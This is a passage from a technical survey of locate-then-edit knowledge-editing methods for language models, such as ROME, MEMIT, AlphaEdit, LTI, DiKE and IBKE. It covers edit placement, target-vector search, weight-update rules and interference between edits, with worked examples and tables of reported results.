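Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation for results like these: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because each layer adds to a running total, an edit to one layer can outweigh another layer's contribution. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the score for "Bill Gates", and no other layer adds to the score for "Bill Gates" or "Steve Jobs". Editing layer 9 to add 6 to the score for "Steve Jobs" changes the answer, although layer 5 still contains the old fact.

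*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a more formal reason. It proves that if altering an MLP's activations along a single direction changes the model's answer, then some rank-one change to the MLP's second matrix, the kind ROME makes, produces the same output at that token. An edit can therefore succeed wherever altering activations this way changes the answer, whether or not the model stores the fact there.

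A successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact was stored. Suppose edits succeed 99 percent of the time at a layer that stores the fact and 96 percent at one that doesn't. If both cases were considered equally likely before the edit, a success raises the probability that the layer stores the fact from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

A fact can have a definite location even when an edit fails to reveal it, as with the old fact in the example with layers 5 and 9. Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as informative about where a model carries information, which is a separate question from where to edit.

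Successful edits at different sites may also work in different ways. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to output that Elon Musk was born in Germany, and converted the vector after each layer into token probabilities. Before the edit, a token associated with South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. This is only one case, but it suggests that the edited model produced its answer differently from the original model.

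### Sites that generalize differently

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localization can help if it targets the components that look up a fact. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so it may instead pick out components that extract and format the fact. To find the lookup stage for facts about athletes, the team trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors. They chose to edit the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly.

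They then fine-tuned only those MLPs in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and tested the edits with multiple-choice questions, a format they had not used for editing. These edits generalized better than edits placed by causal tracing or spread over the whole model. Edits placed by causal tracing often did no better than edits with no localization. Choosing the right site may therefore matter more for making an edit generalize than for making the model state the new fact.

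Models that also handle images provide a clearer example. Suppose a model identifies a photograph as Bill Gates, and someone edits it to answer "Steve Jobs" instead. The edit could change whom the model recognizes in the photograph, or it could leave the recognition intact and change the name the model gives for Gates. In the second case, the model would also answer "Steve Jobs" to a written question asking for Bill Gates's full name. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) call this error entity identity confusion in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*.

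These models pass an image through a vision component and feed the result into a language model together with the text. Earlier research suggests that the language model's early layers combine this input into a representation of the person, and that later layers retrieve facts about them. Wu and colleagues reasoned that an edit made before this representation forms is more likely to change whom the model recognizes. They fine-tuned the model LLaVA-1.5 at different sites:

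| Site of the edit | New name for the image | Confusion in text-only questions | Image questions answered with the old person's facts | Image questions answered with the new person's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Deep layers | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Early layers | 99.5 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 |
| Vision side | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |

Edits to the vision side, the early layers and the deep layers all taught the model the new name, but the edit to the deep layers also caused almost complete confusion. The vision-side edit could not have raised the confusion score, because a text-only question never passes through that part of the model. Text does pass through the early layers, so the result there is more informative. Confusion rose steadily as the researchers moved the edit from early to deep layers.

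Restricting the edit to the vision side did not solve the whole problem. LLaVA still often answered questions about the image with facts about the original person, such as where he went to university, and it also changed many of its answers about similar images of other people. In another model, MiniGPT-4, moving the edit from deep to early layers reduced confusion from 69.7 to 42.3, but edit success fell from 100 to 82.2 percent.

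### Later layers for multi-hop questions

Early layers are not always the better choice. Suppose an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The question "What is the capital city of Spain?" mentions Spain, so the edited early layers receive the key that triggers the edit. But the question "What is the capital city of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship?" doesn't mention Spain, so the model has to work out the country first.

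*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines how GPT-J answers such questions. At the last token of the prompt, information about the unnamed subject (here, Spain) peaked in layers 15 to 17, and information about the answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Removing the subject information at layers 17 to 19 made the right answer less probable. The model identifies Spain only after the edited early layers, then retrieves the capital from later MLPs that still contain the old fact.

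This explains why edits carried over to some two-hop questions much better than to others. With PMET, a locate-then-edit method that changes early layers, the model answered 64.3 percent of questions correctly when the edited fact came first in the chain of reasoning, but only 2.9 percent when it came second, as in the Picasso question.

Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, adds another edit to later layers, using a prompt that reaches the edited fact through a preceding fact. Accuracy on a set of multi-hop questions rose from 15.9 percent with PMET to 28.4 percent with IFMET. Using the extra prompts on early layers gave 15.1 percent, and editing the later layers with the ordinary prompt gave 17.7 percent, so most of the gain required both the extra prompts and the later layers. Without the early edit, the model answered 23.1 percent of the multi-hop questions correctly but stated the edited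 fact only 66.6 percent of the time. The researchers built the extra prompts for their main benchmark from its own facts, so the gains may be smaller on questions that an editor hasn't anticipated.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, isolated the effect of depth by using ROME at one layer of GPT-J at a time. The table gives percentages, with efficacy measured on CounterFact and the rest on a multi-hop benchmark called MQuAKE:

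| Layer | Efficacy | Reworded question about the edited fact (first in the chain) | Two-hop question, edited fact first | Two-hop question, edited fact second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 97 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 94 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 |

Efficacy is nearly the same at layers 5 and 15, but the other columns differ considerably. Deeper edits helped when the edited fact came second and hurt when it came first. They also handled rewordings badly, and He et al. suspect this is because in later layers a subject's key depends more on the wording. Using a different measure, Hase et al. found that edits in later layers disturbed the subject's other properties less.

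An editor could try to cover both positions by writing the fact into several layers. When He and colleagues put copies in six layers, average accuracy on two-hop questions was 31.6 percent, compared with 16.1 percent for the best single layer. But the share of neighbouring facts that the model preserved fell from 76.3 to 17.0 percent, and its text became much more repetitive. A layer that works well for the edit prompt may also fail on the new fact's consequences, so an editor has to compare candidate sites using the questions in the specification.

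Editing more sites may also leave part of the problem unsolved. *ACE* (2025) attributes multi-hop recall to neurons that activate one another across layers and edits more of them. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) argues that IFMET and ACE change where the model writes the answer, but not how it represents the entity that links the two facts.

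## Choosing the new internal representation

After choosing which layers to edit, a locate-then-edit method has to determine what to write there. The edit request supplies only a name, "Steve Jobs", while a layer outputs a vector of thousands of numbers. So before changing any weights, ROME and MEMIT search for a target vector, a new internal representation of Microsoft that leads the model to continue "Microsoft was founded by" with "Steve Jobs".

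### How MEMIT searches

MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and runs its search at the highest of them. Let $h$ be the residual stream vector at the subject's last token after layer 8. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* describes the search roughly as follows:

1. Add a vector $\delta$ to $h$ and let the higher layers run as usual. The weights stay fixed.
2. Run the model on several prompts, each of which puts a different random prefix $x_j$ before "Microsoft was founded by". Average the loss on "Steve Jobs" over these prompts.
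3. Use gradient descent to adjust $\delta$ so that the average loss falls. On GPT-J, this takes 25 steps with a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step) of 0.5.
4. If $\delta$ grows longer than three quarters of the length of $h$, shrink it to that length. For GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, the cap is three tenths.

With $P$ prefixes, the search minimizes

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}-\log p_{h+\delta}\big(\text{Steve Jobs}\mid x_j,\ \text{Microsoft was founded by}\big)$$

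where the subscript means that $h+\delta$ replaces $h$. The result, $z=h+\delta$, is the target vector. MEMIT divides the change among the layers, so that layer 3 supplies a sixth of it, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8.

The random prefixes make the vector work in different contexts. But they vary only the text before the subject, and every prompt still ends with the question of who founded Microsoft. No term in this loss concerns the company's headquarters or founding year.

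### Why many vectors fit

The loss is a single number, while $\delta$ has 4,096 entries in GPT-J. At almost any point in the search, $\delta$ can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the loss, to a first approximation. Holding the loss constant on each of 20 prompts separately would still leave at least 4,076 such directions.

These vectors can have very different effects on other questions, because the model uses the same representation of Microsoft for all of them. A token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the vector at "Microsoft" is identical in "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft was founded in". However, it can contain information that later layers use for one question and ignore for another.

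Suppose $\delta$ has only two entries. For the founder question, later layers add both entries to the score for "Steve Jobs". For the question about the founding year, they add only the second entry. If the edit has to raise the founder score by 6, these vectors all succeed:

| $\delta$ | Length | Added to "Steve Jobs" for the founder | Added to "Steve Jobs" for the founding year |
|---|---|---|---|
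| (6, 0) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 6 | 3 |
| (0, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first vector gives the rule the editor wanted, "for Microsoft's founder, answer Steve Jobs". The last gives something closer to "for Microsoft, answer Steve Jobs". Gradient descent starting from zero would raise both entries equally and arrive at (3, 3), which is also the shortest solution. If "1975" originally led "Steve Jobs" by 2 points on the second question, this edit would put "Steve Jobs" ahead. A cap on length wouldn't solve the problem. A cap of 5, for example, would exclude the harmless vector (6, 0) and allow (3, 3).

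ROME's penalty on changes after "Microsoft is a" narrows the choice somewhat, but it protects only that one continuation.

### How often edits spill over to the same subject

Ye and colleagues tested MEMIT on three recent models using the EVOKE benchmark. They counted how often an edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the correct answer on questions where the new object was wrong. The table shows these percentages before and after the edit:

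| Model | Same subject, another relation | Same relation, another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.18 → 72.93 | 10.44 → 18.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.40 → 70.31 | 16.16 → 21.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.33 → 75.33 | 13.79 → 18.60 |

The unedited models already preferred the new object on some questions about other subjects, so MEMIT added only 5 to 8 percentage points on those questions. It added about 70 points on questions about the edited subject. One would expect this from an edit that changes the representation of Microsoft and leaves that of Amazon mostly unchanged.

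These percentages only compare two probabilities, which could both be small. But the earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who created EVOKE, show that the new object's probability can be large. On questions about the subject's other relations, GPT-J edited with MEMIT gave the new object an average probability of 33.5 percent and the correct answer 2.9 percent. With ROME, the figures were 54.2 and 1.8 percent. The unedited model gave the new object 0.6 percent.

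Other editing methods make different mistakes. Fine-tuned Llama preferred the new object on 88.2 percent of questions about the same subject and 92.2 percent of those about the same relation. With MEND, the figures were 26.0 and 60.1 percent. Neither method searches for a new representation of the subject or confines its errors to the subject, as MEMIT largely does.

Adding unrelated edits does little to reduce overfitting. Zhang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit up to 1,000 facts at once and found little change. Each fact has its own target vector, so changing one company's founder provides almost no information about which vector would be best for another company's edit.

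### Copying the way a model uses its prompt

An editor could look for a target vector that makes the model use the new fact the way it normally uses facts. Zhang and colleagues developed a method for this called Learn the Inference (LTI). They based it on what an unedited model does when the prompt already states the new fact, as in "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Microsoft was founded by".

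LTI runs the unedited model on this longer prompt and searches for an edit that produces similar internal and final results on the short one. Its loss has three terms:

- **Subject representation.** The vector at the subject's last token, in a layer above the edit, should resemble the corresponding vector in the longer prompt.
- **Output distribution.** The probabilities of all possible next tokens should resemble those after the longer prompt.
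- **New knowledge.** The new object should be probable after the edit prompt, including with random prefixes, as in the ordinary search.

In ordinary MEMIT, any further increase in the probability of "Steve Jobs" improves the search objective. LTI's second term penalizes a probability far above its level with the longer prompt.

LTI can be added to either ROME or MEMIT. The results for GPT-J, in percent, were:

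| Measure | ROME | ROME with LTI | MEMIT | MEMIT with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object's probability, other questions about the subject | 54.2 | 10.2 | 33.5 | 20.0 |
| Correct answer's probability, other questions about the subject | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| New object's probability, multi-hop questions | 41.0 | 11.1 | 25.8 | 16.4 |
| Correct answer's probability, multi-hop questions | 18.0 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 17.0 |
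| Paraphrases on which the new object beat the old one | 99.3 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 91.0 |

LTI made the wrong answer much less probable but did less to restore the right one. The unedited model gave correct answers about the subject's other relations an average probability of 7.0 percent, and neither version of LTI brought it back to that level. On multi-hop questions, the correct answer became slightly less probable. LTI therefore mainly prevents the new object from dominating, and it lowers paraphrase scores by a few points.

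The researchers also removed the constraints from ROME with LTI one at a time. Without the output constraint, the method performed about as badly as ordinary ROME, even with the subject constraint in place. Without the subject constraint, it kept some of its advantage over ordinary ROME. Much of LTI's benefit may therefore come from limiting how strongly the edit pushes the answer, with the subject constraint adding more once that limit is in place.

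LTI assumes that a stored fact should work like a fact in the prompt. But when the prompt contains the sentence about Steve Jobs, later tokens can attend to his name. The edited model's prompt has no such sentence, so even a perfect match at "Microsoft" wouldn't reproduce the whole computation.

The unedited model can also misapply the added sentence. When the new fact preceded a question about another subject, unedited GPT-J ranked the new object above the correct answer in about 35 percent of cases. LTI applies its constraints to the edit prompt, not to such questions, so they do not specify which other answers the new fact should affect.

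### A smaller learning rate

Ye and colleagues found that the learning rate can matter more than LTI's constraints. ROME and MEMIT use a learning rate of 0.5 when searching for the new representation, and later methods, including PMET and AlphaEdit, kept this value. It makes the search fast and the loss still converges, so researchers had little reason to question it.

They compared the vectors this search found in 1,031 edits to Llama-3.1-8B with the subject representations in the unedited model. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no cap, the search produced extremely long vectors. The cap shortened them, but their lengths were still far outside the normal range. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 produced vectors in line with normal representations.

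They gave the slower search 100 steps instead of 25 so that it could converge, but its vectors still stay shorter. An optimizer such as Adam, for example, moves each entry by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 25 steps at a rate of 0.5 can move an entry by about 12.5, while 100 steps at 0.01 can move it by only about 1. The learning rate therefore affects where the search ends as well as how quickly it gets there.

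The comparison used a cap of 4, much looser than the 0.75 that the original MEMIT used for GPT-J. If the number has the same meaning in both, $\delta$ could be up to four times as long as $h$, and an edit that reached the cap would produce a target vector three to five times as long as $h$.

Normalization, which rescales a vector before a layer uses it, may explain why such vectors cause overfitting. If $\delta$ is at right angles to $h$ and four times as long, rescaling reduces the original representation of Microsoft to about 24 percent of its former strength. If $\delta$ is only three quarters as long as $h$, 80 percent remains. With the longer vector, information about Microsoft's headquarters or founding year could become too weak for later layers to use.

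Ye and colleagues then compared three versions of MEMIT on EVOKE: the standard method, MEMIT with LTI, and MEMIT with the lower learning rate. The version with the lower rate did better than the LTI version, which kept the rate of 0.5, on every reported measure, including edit success and all four tests of overfitting.

This is a striking result for such a small change, but the comparison used only Llama-3.1-8B and changed the number of steps together with the learning rate. It also left out LTI at the lower rate, so the constraints might still help when the search is better tuned. The comparison does show that two searches can both satisfy the edit request but lead to quite different answers to other questions.

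The 72.93 percent figure for subject overfitting in Llama came from MEMIT's standard settings, so it reflects the high learning rate as well as the ambiguity of the loss. A lower rate makes a better vector more likely but doesn't remove the ambiguity, because many vectors of normal length could still encode "for Microsoft, answer Steve Jobs".

### Separating one relation from the rest

A more direct approach is to identify the part of Microsoft's representation that concerns its founder and edit only that part. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, developed a method called DiKE for this purpose. It uses a small network to divide the subject's vector, $h_s$, into a part related to the edited fact, $z_r$, and an unrelated part, $z_u$. The network also receives $h_r$, the vector at the end of the prompt, which tells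 it which relation the edit concerns:

$$z_r=f(W_1h_s+W_2h_r),\qquad z_u=f(W_3h_s+W_4h_r)$$

Here $f$ is the GELU function. A second network puts the parts back together:

$$\hat{h}_s=W_5z_r+W_6z_u$$

The training has three goals. When $z_r$ replaces the subject's vector, the language model should still give the old answer, "Bill Gates". When $z_u$ replaces it, the model should answer questions about other relations, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters. The two parts should also differ from each other, and the second network should be able to rebuild the original vector from both together. After training, an editor can use the same networks for new edits.

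To make an edit, DiKE searches for a change $\delta$ to $z_r$ and leaves $z_u$ alone. This restriction may not exclude any target vectors. Adding $\delta$ to $z_r$ changes the rebuilt vector by $W_5\delta$, and $W_5$ is a square matrix. If it is invertible, every target vector can be reached by some choice of $\delta$. The separation then works as an inductive bias, making some vectors easier for gradient descent to reach than others. That bias still has a large effect. In an experiment on Llama-3-8B, searching for a change to the original vector instead of $z_r$ substantially reduced preservation of the subject's other facts.

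DiKE has a second safeguard, which penalizes changes to the unrelated part when the method writes the new vector into the weights. The result is MEMIT's weight change multiplied on the left by

$$(W_3^{\top}W_3+I)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $W_3$ is the one that extracts the unrelated part from the subject's vector. If it amplifies a direction by a factor of 3 (a singular value of 3), DiKE reduces MEMIT's change along that direction to a tenth. If it ignores a direction, the change stays as it was. Edits can therefore still move the unrelated part, but only at a cost.

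To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark called FINE-KED, which asks about other facts concerning the edited subject. The table shows average scores for preserving those facts:

| Method | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 87.6 | 80.9 |
| ROME | 50.3 | 53.0 |
| MEMIT | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| MEMIT with extra facts about the subject | 65.9 | 66.3 |
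| DiKE | 71.3 | 70.6 |

DiKE produced the new fact in 99.1 percent of cases on both models and caused a little over half as much damage as MEMIT. It also did better than MEMIT with extra facts to preserve during each edit. On GPT-J, its advantage over MEMIT was 10.1 points when the edited and tested relations had little in common, and 14.6 points when they were closely related, such as a country's head of state and its capital.

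Only 1.39 percent of the subjects in FINE-KED also appeared in the networks' training data, so memorizing particular subjects can't explain most of the improvement. DiKE also preserved the most other facts when the researchers made as many as eight edits to the same subject at once, while ROME's performance fell sharply.

The method assumes that a subject's representation divides usefully by relation, and it learns the division from examples in which facts about other relations should be preserved. If an edit changes who founded Microsoft, this works well for the location of its headquarters, but who ran the company in 1990 may depend on who founded it. A network that puts that fact in the unrelated part will tend to preserve it, whether or not the editor wants it to change. FINE-KED scores can't reveal this problem because the benchmark includes only facts that its creators consider independent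 of the edit.

### Compressing the edit signal

In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead assume that a good edit should retain only the information from the edit request that is needed to answer related questions. The edit should then discard details such as the exact wording of "Microsoft was founded by" but keep the connection between Microsoft and Steve Jobs.

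The Information Bottleneck Knowledge Editor (IBKE) starts with the gradient that fine-tuning would use to teach the model the new fact, rather than searching for a target vector for each fact. One part of a trained network compresses this gradient into a short sequence of vectors, $Z$. Another part uses $Z$ to adjust the gradient and set how strongly each token contributes. IBKE then uses the adjusted gradient to update the model's weights.

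Three terms in the training loss determine what $Z$ should contain:

- The edited model should answer related questions correctly.
- Its answers to unrelated questions should stay close to those of the original model.
- $Z$ should carry little information about the particular edit.

The last term works by turning each entry of $Z$ into a random variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $v$. Its cost is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution:

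$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2+v^2-\log v^2-1\big)$$

An entry with $\mu=0$ and $v=1$ has no penalty, but it is pure noise and carries no information about the edit. An entry with $\mu=2$ and $v=0.1$ carries a clear signal and has a penalty of about 3.8. The network should therefore make an entry precise only if this improves the answers enough to justify the penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

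The best compression strength, $\beta$, depends on which goals matter most. In tests on GPT-2 XL with representations longer than a single vector, edit success and preservation of unrelated answers were usually best at $\beta=0.1$, while generalization was best at $\beta=1$. All three got worse at $\beta=10$, when too little information could pass through. Compression therefore doesn't determine a single editing method, because someone still has to choose how much to compress.

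The training questions matter even more. Chen and colleagues trained IBKE on UniEdit, a large collection of facts and related questions, and tested it on other benchmarks. They then repeated the training with 512 examples from each of three other datasets. The table gives generalization scores for GPT-J, with ROME for comparison:

| Test | ROME | IBKE trained on UniEdit | IBKE with the extra examples |
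|---|---|---|---|
| UniEdit | 64.7 | 95.9 | 94.9 |
| MQuAKE, multi-hop questions | 24.8 | 56.3 | 95.1 |
| CounterFact | 83.8 | 58.3 | 85.3 |

These scores are lenient, because they count an answer token as correct if it is among the model's five most probable predictions. They still clearly show that IBKE generalized very well to the kinds of question in its training data, but much less well to counterfactual edits until it was trained on some examples of them. On CounterFact, it initially did worse than ROME, which needs no such training.

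The extra examples also helped MEND, which has no information bottleneck. Its score on MQuAKE rose from 47.2 to 74.7 percent, so much of the improvement must come from the examples. A more direct test compared IBKE with and without the bottleneck on Qwen3-1.7B after training on a single field of knowledge. When that field was literature, the bottleneck improved generalization by more than 3.5 points in nearly all of the 25 fields tested. This supports the idea that compression helps an editor transfer to new subjects, but the effect is much smaller than the gain from relevant training examples.

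Compression also can't determine which consequences an edit should have. A short representation could encode either "change Microsoft's founder and keep everything else" or "change Microsoft's founder and everything that depends on it". The related and unrelated questions in the training data determine which one it encodes.

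## Choosing among the weight changes that fit

Once an editor has a target vector for Microsoft, they know how much the output of the chosen matrix must change for one key. Call the key $k$ and the required change $r$. The editor needs a matrix $D$ to add to the weights so that

$$Dk=r$$

In a model like GPT-J, this equation leaves tens of millions of weights free, so every editing method needs a further rule to select one $D$. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ largely in this rule, which Ye and colleagues class as a hand-built inductive bias.

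A matrix with one output and three inputs is small enough to work through. Let $k=(1,2,2)$, and suppose the output must rise by 9. A change $D=(d_1,d_2,d_3)$ fits if

$$d_1+2d_2+2d_3=9$$

The solutions form a plane, and every point on it is a successful edit.

### The smallest change

One natural rule picks the $D$ with the smallest Frobenius norm. To find it, split each row of $D$ into a part along $k$ and a part at right angles to $k$. Only the part along $k$ affects $Dk$. The other part makes $D$ larger without helping the edit, so the smallest solution leaves it out:

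$$D=\frac{r\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

In the example $k^{\top}k=1+4+4=9$, so $D=(1,2,2)$.

This rule treats all directions alike. If other keys pointed in every direction equally often and with equal length, it would also minimize the average disturbance to them.

### Weighting by ordinary keys

ROME drops that assumption. To measure which keys the layer normally receives, Meng and colleagues run the model on Wikipedia text and collect the keys. They then compute $C$, which we can take to be the average of $kk^{\top}$ over the sample. (They use the sum, but the scale of $C$ cancels out of ROME's formula.) The average squared disturbance to the outputs for these keys is the trace of $DCD^{\top}$, and ROME minimizes it subject to $Dk=r$.

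ROME's stated objective, $\|\hat{W}K-V\|$, looks different because it includes the stored values $V$. The two objectives agree if the trained weights are already the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* makes this assumption explicit.

The solution follows from Lagrange multipliers. At the minimum, $DC$ must equal $a\,k^{\top}$ for some vector $a$, so $D=a\,k^{\top}C^{-1}$. Substituting this into $Dk=r$ gives $a$, and therefore

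$$D=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

Suppose that in the example $C$ is diagonal with entries 1, 4 and 4. The second and third entries of an ordinary key are then typically twice as large as the first, so changing the second or third weight disturbs ordinary outputs more than changing the first. Since $C^{-1}k=(1,0.5,0.5)$ and $k^{\top}C^{-1}k=3$, $D=(3,1.5,1.5)$. ROME moves some of the change onto the first weight, where ordinary keys are small.

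### Preserving chosen keys exactly

A stricter rule forbids any change at all for certain keys. Put these keys in the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and require $DK_0=0$. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto the directions at right angles to every preserved key. The smallest change that meets both conditions is

$$D=\frac{r\,(Pk)^{\top}}{k^{\top}Pk}$$

If the editor preserves the key (0, 1, 0), the second weight can't change. Then $Pk=(1,0,2)$, $k^{\top}Pk=5$ and $D=(1.8,0,3.6)$.

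The table compares these answers with a fourth solution, (9, 0, 0), which looks arbitrary. "Weighted disturbance" is $DCD^{\top}$ for the $C$ above.

| Rule | $D$ | Sum of squares | Weighted disturbance | Added for key (0, 1, 0) | Added for key (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | (1, 2, 2) | 9 | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| ROME's weighting | (3, 1.5, 1.5) | 13.5 | 27 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Preserve (0, 1, 0) | (1.8, 0, 3.6) | 16.2 | 55.1 | 0 | 1.8 |
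| Arbitrary | (9, 0, 0) | 81 | 81 | 0 | 9 |

All four weight changes raise the output for (1, 2, 2) by 9. On the untested input (1, 0, 0), they add 1, 3, 1.8 and 9, respectively. Each of the first three rules gives a unique answer only because of an assumption about what to preserve and how to measure change. (9, 0, 0) also becomes the only solution if the editor decides to preserve (0, 0, 1) as well as (0, 1, 0). Preserving (1, 0, 0) too would leave no solution.

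More information about ordinary keys doesn't guarantee a better result for a particular key. ROME's rule adds three times as much to (1, 0, 0) as the smallest change does, because few ordinary keys point in that direction. The larger addition is harmful if this key belongs to an obscure fact that should stay the same, but it may help if the key belongs to a question whose answer should change. None of the formulas distinguishes between these two cases.

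### One objective for ROME and MEMIT

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT handles many by stacking their keys in a matrix $K_1$ and the required changes in a matrix $R$. It doesn't insist on an exact fit, and instead minimizes

$$\|DK_1-R\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(DCD^{\top})$$

The first term measures how far the edits fall short, and the second measures the disturbance to ordinary keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(DK_1-R)K_1^{\top}+\lambda DC=0$, and so

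$$D=RK_1^{\top}\big(\lambda C+K_1K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

A typical $\lambda$ is 15,000, which weights the ordinary keys as if they were 15,000 sampled keys, each counting as much as one edit. The editor can't observe the keys the layer learned in training, so MEMIT assumes they resemble a random sample of inputs.

With a single fact, MEMIT's weight change has the same direction as ROME's but is smaller. In the example with $\lambda=1$, it is (2.25, 1.125, 1.125), which raises the output by 6.75 instead of 9. With $\lambda=0.1$, the output rises by about 8.7.

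*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as solving the same "preservation-memorization" problem. ROME treats memorization as a strict condition, while MEMIT trades it off against preservation. Researchers had often credited the methods with different abilities because MEMIT also spreads its edits over several layers. When Gupta and colleagues restricted both methods to one layer and made single edits, both had a combined score for efficacy, generalization and locality of 92.34 on GPT-J. On Llama-2-7B, ROME scored 91.69 and MEMIT scored 90.86.

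They also extended ROME's strict condition to many facts, in a method called EMMET:

$$D=R\big(K_1^{\top}C^{-1}K_1\big)^{-1}K_1^{\top}C^{-1}$$

Gupta and colleagues had expected exact edits to do less damage to the model's other abilities. But EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically in batches of up to 10,000 facts, and both harmed Llama-2-7B's performance on four language tasks to a similar degree. They suggest that exactness doesn't help because the key is only an average over several contexts.

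There is also a simpler explanation. The matrix that EMMET has to invert was numerically unstable, so they added a small multiple of the identity, $\alpha I$ with $\alpha=0.1$. A standard matrix identity then gives

$$R\big(K_1^{\top}C^{-1}K_1+\alpha I\big)^{-1}K_1^{\top}C^{-1}=RK_1^{\top}\big(\alpha C+K_1K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is MEMIT's formula with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$. The stabilized EMMET is therefore no longer exact, and the experiments compared two settings of the same rule. This also fits the finding that both methods reached the same peak performance, but EMMET needed a larger weight on preservation to do so.

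### AlphaEdit

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed the stricter approach of preserving old keys exactly. They argued that methods like MEMIT give too much weight to the new facts and let the damage to old ones build up. AlphaEdit collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, computes the projection $P$ and allows only changes that pass through it. It also penalizes the size of the change and any disturbance to the keys of earlier edits, $K_p$. The result is

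$$D=RK_1^{\top}P\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I\big)^{-1}$$

The $I$ comes from the size penalty. In the three-input example, the penalty shrinks the weight change from (1.8, 0, 3.6) to (1.5, 0, 3), and this smaller change raises the output by 7.5.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and then tested all of them on CounterFact:

| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
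|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

The AlphaEdit paper reports that adding the projection improved most locate-then-edit methods by an average of 36.7 percent. The benefit depended on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT already had an efficacy of 98.6, and AlphaEdit's main advantage was in specificity, 75.5 against MEMIT's 63.6.

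Fang and colleagues also prove that the edits leave the preserved outputs unchanged, but specificity on Llama-3 still fell by more than 20 points. The proof covers only keys in the sample, so outputs for a neighbouring subject can change if its key lies outside their span. The proof also requires an exact null space, which AlphaEdit only approximates. The eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ are rarely exactly zero, so the method treats those below 0.01 as zero.

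### Interference between edits

Each rule chooses a good change for the facts at hand, but keeping a model up to date requires repeated edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), an early study of the effect of repeated editing, reports 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, made one at a time. Scores on neighbouring facts fell continuously with both ROME and MEMIT, and GPT-J forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

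Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition* (2025), worked out how this interference arises under ROME's formula. After edits with keys $k_1,\dots,k_n$ and required changes $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the output for some other key $k_j$ has changed by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(k_i,k_j)\,r_i,\qquad p(k_i,k_j)=\frac{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_i}$$

For the keys (1, 2, 2) and (1, 0, 0) in the example, $p$ is one third, so an edit that adds 9 to one output adds 3 to the other. The coefficient $p$ is zero only if the two keys are at right angles after whitening, a rescaling that turns $C$ into the identity matrix.

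When a network with thousands of dimensions stores many more facts than it has dimensions, the facts' directions can't all be at right angles to one another. They can be nearly at right angles, an arrangement researchers call superposition. Hu and colleagues computed $p$ for every pair among 128 facts in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. In every layer, most values were close to zero but some were much larger. Facts were further apart in larger models.

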